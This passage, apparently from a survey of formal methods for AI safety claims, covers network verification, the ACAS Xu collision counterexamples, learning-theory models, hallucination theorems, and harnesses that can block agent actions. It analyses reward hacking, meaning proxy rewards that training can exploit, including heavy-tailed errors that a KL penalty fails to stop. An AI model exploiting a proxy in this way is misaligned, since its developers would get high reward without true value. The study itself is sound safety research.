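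Murray developed the proofs with generative AI tools and then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. A proof checker has verified the theory, but nobody has verified the Python program that issues the certificates. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in this kind of unverified code around a verified core.

One could instead verify the network's program code directly, using general software verifiers that reason about computer arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the tasks, an incorrect one on 3 percent, and no verdict on the rest.

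In theory, finite arithmetic need not make verification harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) studies quantized networks, whose numbers all belong to a fixed finite format. If the specification consists of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, deciding whether some input violates it is NP-complete, as it is for networks that compute in exact fractions. Roughly, a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but no known method always finds one quickly.

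Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to specifications that refer to individual bits, although an earlier result had given some readers the impression that quantization itself makes the problem harder. Even with such specifications, the problem stays NP-complete if the network is already in its final format. If the format is a separate part of the problem, a short description can stand for very long numbers, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. That holds for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed-length exponent, while the exact difficulty for floating-point formats in general is still open. All these results concern the worst case as networks grow, so they do not conflict with the poor performance of today's software verifiers.

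### Checking a flight once a second

When a network controls a vehicle, the proof also has to cover what happens between decisions. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when to turn away from an intruder. Its designers stored precomputed advice in a very large table, and researchers later trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce an early version of that table in about a thousandth of the space. Once a second, one of the networks receives the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft and gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

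These networks became a standard test for verification tools, but most of the work concerned single decisions. Researchers verified, for example, that the system advises a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The aircraft may still collide, because the turn can come too late or a later advisory can undo it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, placed the networks in a model of flight. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. Real conditions would be worse, so the system should at least be safe under these.

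To make the problem finite, Bak and Tran rounded the state of the two aircraft before passing it to a network. Their first grid had steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. All states in a grid cell then lead to the same advisory, so one run of the network is enough to find it. The method works for networks of any size or type because it doesn't require analyzing their layers. This state quantization changes only the network's input, not its internal arithmetic, and the aircraft in the model still move smoothly.

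The search runs backwards from collisions, defined as states in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Bak and Tran divided all such states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this step second by second. If no earlier states remain, the system never reaches that group. If the search reaches a separation of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from ordinary flight to a collision.

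Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran took a starting point from each path they found and replayed the flight with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they halved one of the grid's steps and searched again. The first grid yielded counterexamples within a minute, and the original networks produced the same collisions. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the path.

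Random testing would have found few of these cases. In simulated encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, they found about one collision in every 14 batches.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the search found no path to a collision, which proves the quantized system safe in that range. They note that this does not prove the original system safe, because its networks receive unrounded inputs and may give different advice.

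The model also leaves a gap by checking for collisions only once a second. Each aircraft can fly at up to 1,200 feet per second, so two meeting head-on can approach each other at 2,400 feet per second. At that speed, they cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 1,000/2,400 seconds, or about 0.42 seconds. Suppose they are 1,200 feet apart at one check. They collide half a second later, but at the next check the model has them 1,200 feet apart again, flying away from each other. Both checks find a safe distance, so the model misses the collision. A once-a-second check can therefore support the verdict "unsafe", because aircraft that are too close at a checked moment really are too close, but not the verdict "safe".

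Bak and Tran mention that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states it considers. For aircraft at equal altitude, an enlargement of 1,200 feet is enough, because no moment is more than half a second from a check and the distance between the aircraft changes by at most 1,200 feet in that time. So if a once-a-second search showed that the aircraft are never within 1,700 feet of each other at a check, they would never be within 500 feet at any time. This requirement is much stricter, and a safe system could easily fail it.

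### When a digital clock is enough

For some systems, checking only at whole-number times is as reliable as checking at every moment. In *What good are digital clocks?*, Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli (1992) asked what a proof of correctness at whole-number times shows about a system whose state can change at any moment, such as a railway signal that switches between red and green.

Their answer rounds all the event times in a history using a single threshold between 0 and 1. Times whose fractional part is at most the threshold are rounded down, and the rest are rounded up. Different thresholds can give different roundings of the same history. Events at 0.3 and 5.4 seconds become 0 and 5 with a threshold of 0.5, 0 and 6 with a threshold of 0.35, and 1 and 6 with a threshold of 0.2.

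*A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) restates the result in terms of two conditions. The system must permit every rounding of any history it permits, and a history must meet the requirement whenever all its roundings do. If both conditions hold and some real history violates the requirement, at least one of its roundings also violates it. The system permits that rounding, so a check at whole seconds would have found it.

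Suppose an alarm is required to sound within 5 seconds of a fault. If the fault occurs at 0.3 seconds and the alarm sounds at 5.4, the delay is 5.1 seconds, and rounding the times to 0 and 6 reveals the violation. Rounding can reveal any delay longer than 5 seconds in this way, but it can't reveal a violation of the requirement that two events never occur exactly half a second apart, because whole-number times never differ by half a second.

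The condition on the system can fail too. Suppose an event must occur more than 0 but less than 1 second after the start. If events can occur only at whole seconds, the system has no permitted history, so every safety claim about it is vacuously true.

The result does not justify the once-a-second check of the aircraft, because rounding the times at which two aircraft reach given positions usually produces a flight that requires speeds or turns the model does not permit.

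### Proofs that cover every instant

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove safety for continuous motion over unlimited time. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for hybrid systems, in which a controller acts in discrete steps while the physical world changes continuously.

Their running example is a car that must not hit the car in front, which drives at a constant speed. Let *p* be the gap between the cars, *v* the speed at which the gap is closing, and *B* the strongest braking available. Ignoring any delay, the car can still avoid a crash if *p* is greater than *v*²/2*B*, the same braking distance as for the warehouse robot. Under full braking, *p* and *v*²/2*B* both shrink at the rate *v*, so the difference between them stays constant. If the condition holds when the car starts to brake, it therefore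 holds at every instant until the gap stops closing, including between the controller's checks.

An invariant is a condition that every cycle of the controller preserves. If it holds at the start, it holds after any number of cycles, so the proof needs no limit on how long the system runs.

The proof so far covers a control envelope, not a neural network. The envelope is a set of rules for which accelerations are allowed in each situation. Full braking is always allowed, and anything gentler is allowed only if the car will still be safe when the controller next acts. Teuber and colleagues then verify that, in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network outputs an action the envelope allows, so the safety proof covers the network too. Like the early ACAS Xu properties, this property concerns a single decision, but the researchers derived it from a proof about motion.

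They applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance, from a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. They assumed an intruder in level flight, left out the advisory "clear of conflict", and analyzed each of the eight possible previous advisories separately. In two of the eight cases, the networks' advice never leads to a collision if the flight starts within the invariant. The other six have counterexamples, and they mapped all the regions that contain them. In one counterexample, the network advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide.

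A less complete search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples even in the two cases that had been proved safe. Those two proofs cover unbounded continuous time, but they assume that the intruder flies level.

They also treat the network as a function on real numbers, so the rounding problem arises again. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses it by including errors in sensing, computation and movement in the model. It describes control as a game in which a "good Demon" chooses the actions and a "bad Angel" introduces the errors. A proof has to show that the Demon can keep the system safe whatever the Angel does within its limits.

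Finding invariants and envelopes takes skill, and researchers have begun to use language models for this kind of work. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) prompts a language model for a simple strategy that maintains safety, along with any starting conditions and assumptions the strategy needs. A later step translates the strategy into formal constraints. Having the assumptions listed helps with a cross-check, which starts from such a list.

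### Fixed and randomized choices

A model can treat an agent's options as discrete or continuous even when the treatment of numbers and time is settled. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to train an AI system on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what its designers want. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reward function gives each policy an average score. The proxy and the true reward are "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true score.

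Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy is the same but leaves out the kitchen. If the robot can only clean each room or leave it, it has eight policies, and the pair of rewards is unhackable. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy score gains at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the true reward never falls.

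The same pair of rewards becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The attic policy scores 0.5 on average under both rewards. The kitchen policy scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The attic policy is therefore better under the proxy but worse under the true reward.

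Skalse and colleagues prove in general that once the robot may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random, only two kinds of unhackable pairs of reward functions remain. Either one of the functions is trivial, giving every policy the same score, or the two rank all policies in the same order.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If policies are points on a map, the two rewards are like evenly sloping hillsides above it. Unless one hillside is flat or both slope in the same direction, some step leads uphill on one and downhill on the other. The step can be as short as one likes, so such a step exists even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

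For a finite set of policies, the conclusion reverses. If at least two of the policies behave differently, then any true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into a function that reverses some ranking. Before any ranking reverses, two policies with different true rewards must tie. The function at that first tie is a suitable proxy, because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. (The change has to avoid functions under which all policies tie.) With a continuous range of policies there is no first tie, because some pair of very similar policies switches order as soon as the change begins. Learning theory has a similar reversal between thresholds on finitely many numbers and thresholds anywhere on a line.

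The continuous result seems the better guide to real AI systems, even though computers are discrete. Strictly speaking, a network with 32-bit parameters can express only finitely many policies, because its parameters have finitely many possible settings. But these policies are packed so densely that a tiny change to the reward would probably produce the first tie, leaving a proxy almost identical to the true reward. The finite theorem also guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, so a designer can't use it to check whether an existing proxy is safe.

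The result is strict, however, because a pair counts as hackable even if the two rewards disagree only about policies that training would never produce, or if the loss of true reward is negligible. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser definition that ignores disagreements in which the true scores differ by less than a set amount. They also stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking.

Later claims of unhackability hold only relative to the policy set they consider. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove that a repaired reward function is unhackable relative to just two policies: the best policy under the repaired reward and a reference policy. If the best policy beats the reference policy on the repaired reward, it is no worse on the true reward. The theorem does not cover any other policy, such as an intermediate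 policy during training.

### Signs that a result will survive

The best sign that a safety claim will hold in both discrete and continuous models is an explicit margin larger than the error introduced by changing the model. Murray's certificate has such a margin, and so would an aircraft search with a 1,700-foot zone. If a theorem states only that some quantity stays above zero, a reviewer can ask how far above and compare the answer with the rounding error or the distance the system can travel between checks.

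Some proofs include discrete effects from the start. In *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues generate controllers for physical systems by a method that accounts for the limited precision of the controller's arithmetic. The proof then needs no separate step to extend it from real-number arithmetic, provided the controller runs in the number format assumed in the proof.

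The form of the requirement also matters, since "within 5 seconds" still works when time is measured in whole seconds but "never exactly half a second apart" does not. A reviewer should be wary of any proof that requires two quantities to be exactly equal, or that relies on arbitrarily small steps, as the theorem about stochastic policies does.

If no margin is available, the checker can make the grid finer and see whether the result changes. Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft used steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. If the proof still held with steps half and then a quarter of that size, that would justify somewhat more trust in the original system, although a collision could still lie between the grid points.

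## Probabilistic versus worst-case models

A model also needs an assumption about where a system's inputs come from, which may be a probability distribution or an adversary. This choice matters even when a learner has only one number to find.

### Learning a cut-off

Suppose pressure is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pump is safe at any pressure up to some limit *a* and unsafe above it. A learner sees some pressures labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and has to predict the labels of others. A cautious learner might call a pressure safe only if it is no higher than the highest pressure already labelled safe.

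In the probabilistic model, every pressure comes independently from one fixed distribution, which the learner does not need to know. The cautious rule is wrong only about pressures between its highest safe example and *a*. Take the band of pressures just below *a* that has total probability *ε*. Once a single example lands in this band, the rule's error rate is at most *ε*. The probability that *m* examples all miss the band is (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−*εm*), and this is no more than *δ* if

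*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) ln(1/*δ*)

For *ε* = *δ* = 0.01, 461 examples are enough for the learner to be 99 percent confident that it will mislabel at most 1 percent of future pressures. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and Leslie Valiant introduced the model behind it in a 1984 paper. Blum's *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* applies the argument used here to a much harder problem.

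In the worst-case version, an adversary presents one pressure at a time, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then reveals the answer. The adversary can give any answers, as long as a single cut-off fits them all. It can start with 0.5 and contradict whatever the learner predicts. If the learner predicts "safe", the adversary answers "unsafe" and presents 0.25 next. If the learner predicts "unsafe", the adversary answers "safe" and presents 0.75 next. The adversary forces a mistake in every round by always choosing the middle of the range where *a* could still lie. On the real line, this range can always be halved again, so the number of mistakes has no bound.

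If the pressures are 32-bit numbers, they can take at most 2³² values, about 4.3 billion. The learner can predict each label by a majority vote of all the cut-offs still possible. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of those cut-offs, so the learner makes at most 32 mistakes. Blum describes this method, known as the halving algorithm.

However, the figures 461 and 32 belong to different rules. If an adversary presents every safe pressure in order, starting from the lowest, the cautious rule calls each one unsafe and makes about 4.3 billion mistakes, all of them false alarms. It never calls an unsafe pressure safe, no matter who picks the pressures, as long as the labels are correct and the limit does not move. So the safety claim, which is the one most people would care about, holds in both models, and only the claim about the rule's usefulness depends on the distribution.

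### Two measures of difficulty

Learning theorists measure how hard a class of rules is to learn with a different number in each model.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1 because they can label any single pressure safe or unsafe, but cannot label the lower of two pressures unsafe and the higher one safe. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that a class is learnable from random examples, whatever the distribution, essentially when its VC dimension is finite.

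The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds in which an adversary can force the learner to make a mistake every time. The adversary may choose each input after seeing the learner's last prediction, whereas the inputs for the VC dimension are all fixed in advance. Threshold classifiers have VC dimension 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite on the real line and at most 32 for 32-bit numbers.

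A guarantee against the adversary carries over to random examples. Suppose a learner makes at most 32 mistakes and changes its rule only after a mistake, so that it uses at most 33 rules. It receives random examples until one rule gets 811 in a row right, and then keeps that rule. A rule that is wrong more than 1 percent of the time gets 811 in a row right with probability below 0.01/33, so the chance of keeping any such rule is below 1 percent. This takes at most 33 × 811 = 26,763 examples. The result is a transfer theorem, but a direct proof for the cautious rule needed only 461 examples.

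Blum shows that the transfer fails in the other direction for learners with realistic limits on computing time, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography relies on them. Blum constructs a numbered sequence of strings in which any labelled string makes it easy to compute all the later ones but not the earlier ones. An adversary who controls only the order of the examples can present the sequence backwards and make the learner wrong nearly half the time. If the learner instead sees 99 random examples, about 99 percent of the distribution should lie after the earliest string seen, and the learner can compute that part.

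### An adversary with an unsteady hand

Worst-case models can also be too pessimistic. The simplex method, a standard way to find the best solution under linear constraints, runs quickly in practice but takes exponential time on specially constructed inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented smoothed analysis to explain this. In their model, an adversary chooses the input, which is then perturbed slightly at random.

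*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) uses a more general form. In each round, the adversary chooses the distribution of the next input after seeing all earlier rounds. The distribution must be *σ*-smooth, meaning that no set of inputs may have more than 1/*σ* times the probability it would have if all inputs were equally likely. With *σ* = 1, the adversary has no choice, and as *σ* shrinks towards 0, it gains more freedom.

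For the pump, *σ* = 0.01 means that the adversary can confine the next pressure to a band 0.01 wide, but no narrower. Suppose the learner predicts as if *a* were at the midpoint of the range where it could still lie. Each mistake then at least halves that range. After 27 mistakes, the range is at most 2⁻²⁷ wide, and the next pressure falls inside it with probability at most 2⁻²⁷/0.01, or about 0.00000075. Over a million rounds, the learner therefore makes fewer than 28 mistakes on average, whereas an adversary without the restriction could force a million.

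Haghtalab and colleagues prove a far more general result, in which the labels need not follow any rule in the class. They measure a learner by its regret, which is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single rule in the class. For *T* rounds and a class with VC dimension *d*, regret grows roughly as follows, ignoring some logarithmic factors:

| Source of inputs | Regret |
|---|---|
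| Distributions fixed in advance | √(*Td*) |
| *σ*-smooth adversary | √(*Td* log(1/*σ*)) |
| Unrestricted adversary | √(*T* × Littlestone dimension) |

Smoothing therefore restores the VC dimension as the measure of difficulty, and *σ* enters only through its logarithm. The proof embeds the adversary's *T* inputs in a collection of independent, uniformly random inputs that is larger by a factor of 1/*σ*, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose the learner fails only when many inputs cluster in some small region. Then any failure means the larger collection also clusters there, which is easily shown to be unlikely because its inputs are independent and uniform.

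*Online Learning* (2011) raised the possibility that smoothing could make classes of infinite Littlestone dimension learnable. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) left open whether an adaptive smoothed adversary could make some class of finite VC dimension unlearnable. A proof that a good learner exists may not give a practical algorithm, and *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) describes earlier algorithms with regret based on the VC dimension as computationally inefficient.

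Smoothness alone is not enough for every problem. Haghtalab and colleagues also consider a task in which a program receives vectors one by one and must add or subtract each to keep the running total small. If *σ* is small enough, a smooth adversary can still force the total to grow about as fast as an unrestricted one can. To rule this out, they also require the distributions to be isotropic, which roughly means favouring no direction.

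Anyone who uses a smoothed model for a safety claim should be able to name the source of the noise. For example, a pressure sensor has measurement error that an attacker cannot remove, but someone typing a prompt into a chatbot controls every character, and no noise is added afterwards.

### Variants that proved equivalent

In the 1980s, researchers defined PAC learning in several slightly different ways, and it was not obvious whether theorems about one version applied to the others. *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1988) gave conditions under which exactly the same classes can be learned in polynomial time under the different versions.

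One difference between the models was whether the learner drew all its examples from a single distribution or requested positive and negative examples separately, each from its own distribution. A one-distribution learner can work with two sources if a fair coin decides which source supplies each example and the target error is set to *ε*/2. The overall error is the average of the errors on the two sources, so neither can exceed *ε*. In the other direction, a two-source learner can work with a single distribution if the examples are sorted by label. If one label is too rare to supply enough examples, a rule that never predicts it will rarely be wrong.

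The models also differed in whether the learner had to state a rule or only predict the next input's label. A prediction program and its stored examples already form a rule, if the rule may take any form a computer can evaluate quickly. Warmuth, in *Towards Representation Independence in PAC Learning*, also reports that learners gain nothing essential from being told the size of the hidden rule in advance. A learner can guess a small size, test the result on fresh examples, and double the guess if the result is poor.

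Haussler and colleagues also linked PAC learning to the problem of finding a rule that fits every example in a given list. Warmuth explains that a PAC learner can solve this problem if the examples are equally likely and the allowed error, *ε*, is small enough. With 50 different examples, each has probability 0.02. A rule that gets one wrong has an error of at least 0.02, so a rule with an error of at most 0.01 must get all 50 right.

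In *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, Kearns regards equivalences like these as evidence that the original model is robust to reasonable changes. That seems fair when the question is which classes are learnable, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the model uses one distribution or two. But all the variants assume that the learner faces the same distribution in use as in training, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

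Kearns illustrates the assumption with a child learning to recognize life-threatening situations. A child in the jungle may never see an oncoming truck, and within the model this is harmless, because the child is unlikely to meet one. If the child moves to a city, the model offers no guarantee until the child has learned from examples there.

Equivalent models can also require very different numbers of examples. Suppose one situation in a million is dangerous, and a learner should miss at most 1 percent of the dangerous ones. If it can request dangerous examples directly, it needs 461 of them for a problem like the pump. With a single distribution, even a rule that never predicts danger has an overall error of only one in a million. To guarantee the 1 percent miss rate, the overall error has to be below 0.00000001, for which the formula gives about 460 million examples.

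### Two theorems about hallucination

Since 2024, researchers have proved two theorems about hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements, that seem to contradict each other.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function from input strings to output strings, and assume that each input has exactly one correct output. They number the inputs from 0, and do the same for every language model in a list, counting each stage of training as a separate model. They then define the correct answer to input *i* to be different from the answers that models 0 through *i* give to it. Language model 5 is therefore wrong on input 5 and every later input. This technique, called diagonalization, goes back to Georg Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

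A single computable language model counts as a list of one, so for each such model there is a set of correct answers on which it errs infinitely often. This set depends on the model, because Xu and colleagues construct the correct answers from the model's own outputs to make it fail. They conclude that real language models must hallucinate because the formal world of the proof is part of the real one, but the proof does not show that the facts people ask about resemble the constructed answers. They support the conclusion separately with tasks that need more computing time than current designs allow, such as listing all strings of length *n*.

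Xu and colleagues' definition also differs from the adversary's game with the pump. The class of functions that equal 0 on all but finitely many inputs has infinite Littlestone dimension, so an adversary can force any number of mistakes. But a learner that answers 0 except where training has shown otherwise will eventually see all the exceptions and always be right from then on, so by their definition it does not hallucinate. Two worst-case models can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same class.

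In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) first strengthen the negative result by constructing one set of correct answers on which every computable language model errs infinitely often. They then prove that, for any set of correct answers and any input distribution, enough good training data makes the probability of error as small as desired.

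The proof uses a program that memorizes its training examples and returns an empty string for any other input. Some finite set of inputs has almost all the probability, so a large enough training set will probably include nearly all the likely inputs. The theorem requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as later inputs, and every training answer to be acceptable.

Both theorems can hold at once because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose that input 1 arrives with probability 1/2, input 2 with probability 1/4, input 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A program that answers the first *k* inputs correctly and all the rest wrongly has these error probabilities:

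| Inputs answered correctly | Inputs answered wrongly | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | Infinitely many | 1 in 1,024 |
| First 20 | Infinitely many | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| First 30 | Infinitely many | 1 in 1,073,741,824 |

If 99.5 percent of inputs have at most 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet, the formula in the proof gives about 1.7 × 10³⁴ examples for an error probability of 1 percent at 99 percent confidence. Suzuki and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, every method needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with input length. They stress that real language models need far fewer, since language has patterns that a memorizing program does not use.

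### When a small probability is not small enough

Suzuki and colleagues argue that the probability of errors matters in practice, not the number of inputs that cause them. They cite Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, which underlies data compression and in which a loss of information counts as negligible if its probability can be made as small as desired. They add that whether this is acceptable depends on the application.

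The argument works as an answer to Xu and colleagues. Diagonalization does not explain why a chatbot gives a wrong answer to an ordinary question, because the errors it guarantees might all occur on inputs that nobody will ever enter. Any real machine also has a maximum input length, so it may be unable to accept any of the infinitely many inputs on which errors are guaranteed. The data, the training method or limits on computation are much more likely to cause wrong answers to ordinary questions.

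The argument is weaker when some errors do far more damage than others. Suppose that in the example above, a wrong answer to input *i* costs 2ⁱ dollars. A wrong answer to input 21 then costs about 2.1 million dollars, and that input arrives about once in 2.1 million times, so it adds one dollar to the expected loss. Every later input adds another dollar, so the expected loss is infinite for every row of the table, even though the probability of an error falls to one in a billion. If no single error can cost more than *B*, the expected loss is at most *B* times the probability of an error. A safety claim based on Suzuki and colleagues' theorem therefore also needs a limit on damage, which the theorem does not supply.

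Even a small error probability can produce many errors at scale. At one error in 1,048,576, a service that answers a billion questions a day makes about 950 errors daily.

Users who look for failures change the distribution of inputs. Someone who knows that the program fails on input 21 can get a wrong answer every time by entering it. An attacker who doesn't know this but draws 1,048,576 inputs at random has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and can then publish it for others to use. An automated search could do this with little compute if nobody limits the number of attempts.

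A smoothed model covers users who are neither random nor fully adversarial. If no set of inputs is more than *K* times as likely in use as in training, an error probability of *ε* in training becomes at most *Kε* in use. For *ε* = 1/1,048,576 and *K* = 1,000, that limit is about 0.1 percent. A published attack that thousands of people copy would make some inputs more likely than any reasonable *K* allows.

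Xu and colleagues' theorem is still not a good guide to attacks, because it doesn't identify the inputs that fail or show that anyone could find them. They warn that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. This advice is sensible, but it rests more on how much harm errors can do than on diagonalization. They also note that the theorem doesn't apply to a system that gets information from outside its training examples, and that a language model that always declines to answer never hallucinates.

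### Light and heavy tails

Probabilistic models can differ in which distributions they permit, and a safety claim can depend on how likely those distributions make extreme values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a common way of training language models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimize for it.

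In this kind of training, the reward is a proxy equal to an output's true value plus some error. Developers penalize the language model for departing from its original behaviour to stop it from exploiting the errors. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become.

Suppose the errors are independent of true value and have a heavy tail, with an error above *t* occurring with probability 1/*t*³ for every *t* of at least 1. Under the original behaviour, an error above one billion has probability 10⁻²⁷. Now suppose the language model produces an output with such an error with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. The average reward rises to about a million or more, while the average true value stays the same. The KL penalty is only about 0.001 × ln(10²⁴) ≈ 0.055. Even rarer outputs with even larger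 errors can push the penalty towards zero and the reward towards infinity.

Bell-curve errors behave differently because their tails are light, meaning that the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size. With a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.055 can raise the average error by at most √(2 × 0.055), or about 0.33. If true value also follows an independent bell curve of the same width, the best behaviour under a penalty of *β* times the KL divergence raises both averages by 1/*β*. Weakening the penalty then increases both the error and the true value. This gain in true value requires independence as well as light tails, because outputs with large errors might otherwise also be the worst ones.

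Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing learned reward functions and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They caution that other sources of reward could have heavy tails, which are common in the real world. Tails are also hard to measure because ordinary samples leave out the extreme outputs that matter.

A designer can change the penalty instead of relying on light tails. The chi-squared divergence averages the likelihood ratio rather than its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, the ratio is 10²⁴ and the penalty is about 10²¹, which would rule out the exploit. More generally, if the errors have finite variance, a limit on this divergence also limits how far the average error can rise. This guarantee fails if the variance is infinite, so the designer still has to assume something about the tail, but much less than before.

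### Who or what picks the inputs

In the heavy-tailed example, the training process finds the exploit without any malicious person involved. It searches for outputs with high reward, and if errors produce the highest rewards, it selects errors. A reviewer should treat any strong search as an adversary, whether it comes from an attacker, a training algorithm or a system looking for the plan with the highest score.

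A probability distribution is a reasonable model of wear, weather and sensor noise because they are not adversarial. The distribution has to be based on data from the conditions in which the system will run, and someone has to notice when those conditions change. For example, the collision rate in Bak and Tran's simulated flights depends on how the simulator selected encounters, while their backward search from collisions did not require selecting any.

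A worst-case model is better when someone gains from a failure, but it should still describe what that person can do. An adversary who can change anything defeats every system, so a theorem that assumes one is useless. If attackers can alter an image only slightly, or send only 1,000 requests a day, the model can include that limit, but the safety case then has to show that the limit holds.

In most public systems, nearly all users ask ordinary questions, a few probe for weaknesses, and earlier answers influence what people ask next. It then helps to make a separate claim for each kind of error. The pump's learner can have a worst-case guarantee against calling an unsafe pressure safe and a probabilistic one against false alarms, so a change in the distribution would waste time and money on false alarms but would not make the pump dangerous.

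## Finite versus asymptotic models

The guarantees for the pump's learner included numbers, such as 461 examples or 32 mistakes, which anyone can compare with the data at hand. Many theorems instead describe a limit, such as an error that goes to zero as the number of examples grows. This means that for any tolerance, the error stays within it once there are enough examples, but the theorem may not specify how many are enough.

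Suppose the error after *n* examples is at most *C*/√*n* for some constant *C*. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 then takes 10,000 examples if *C* is 1, and 10 billion if *C* is 1,000. Papers often write such a bound as O(1/√*n*), which leaves out *C*. The rate matters even more, since an error of 1/ln *n* also goes to zero but takes about 10⁴³ examples to reach 0.01. Cryptographers distinguish "asymptotic" security statements, which omit such numbers, from "concrete" ones, which give them. Theorems about computers with unlimited memory or networks of unlimited width leave out the same information.

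### How long a guarantee lasts

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure in *n* steps is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, *n* × 10⁻⁶. If the failures are independent, the exact probability is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Steps | Union bound | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At most 1% | 0.995% |
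| 100,000 | At most 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | No information | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | No information | 99.995% |

An agent that makes one decision per second takes 10,000 steps in under three hours and a million in about 12 days. A thousand copies together take a million steps in 17 minutes.

If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of failure but the steps are not independent, the probability of failure within a million steps could be anywhere from one in a million to one. If one system in a million has a defect that makes it fail at every step, and the others never fail, the risk stays at one in a million however long the system runs. If instead a counter starts at a random whole number from one to a million, drops by one at each step, and causes a failure when it reaches zero, failure within a million steps is certain.

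If every step has the same nonzero chance of failure, independent of the other steps, failure is certain in the limit. This holds whether the chance is one in ten or one in 10³⁰, so the limit cannot be used to choose between systems with those two chances. Failure is also certain in the limit if the chance at step *t* is 10⁻⁶/*t*, but the risk over the first trillion steps is less than 3 in 100,000.

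In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) prove a finite-horizon guarantee for agents built from language models. A harness is software that sits between the agent and its tools and can execute, change or block each action the agent proposes. Their worst-case model has finitely many states, and it lets the agent propose any action on one list and the environment respond with any disturbance on another. They use it to work out from which states a harness can keep the system safe forever.

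A real system may depart from these lists, or a sensor may give a reading that the model rules out. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, the chance of such a breach at step *t* is at most *ε*ₜ. Over *H* steps, the union bound gives

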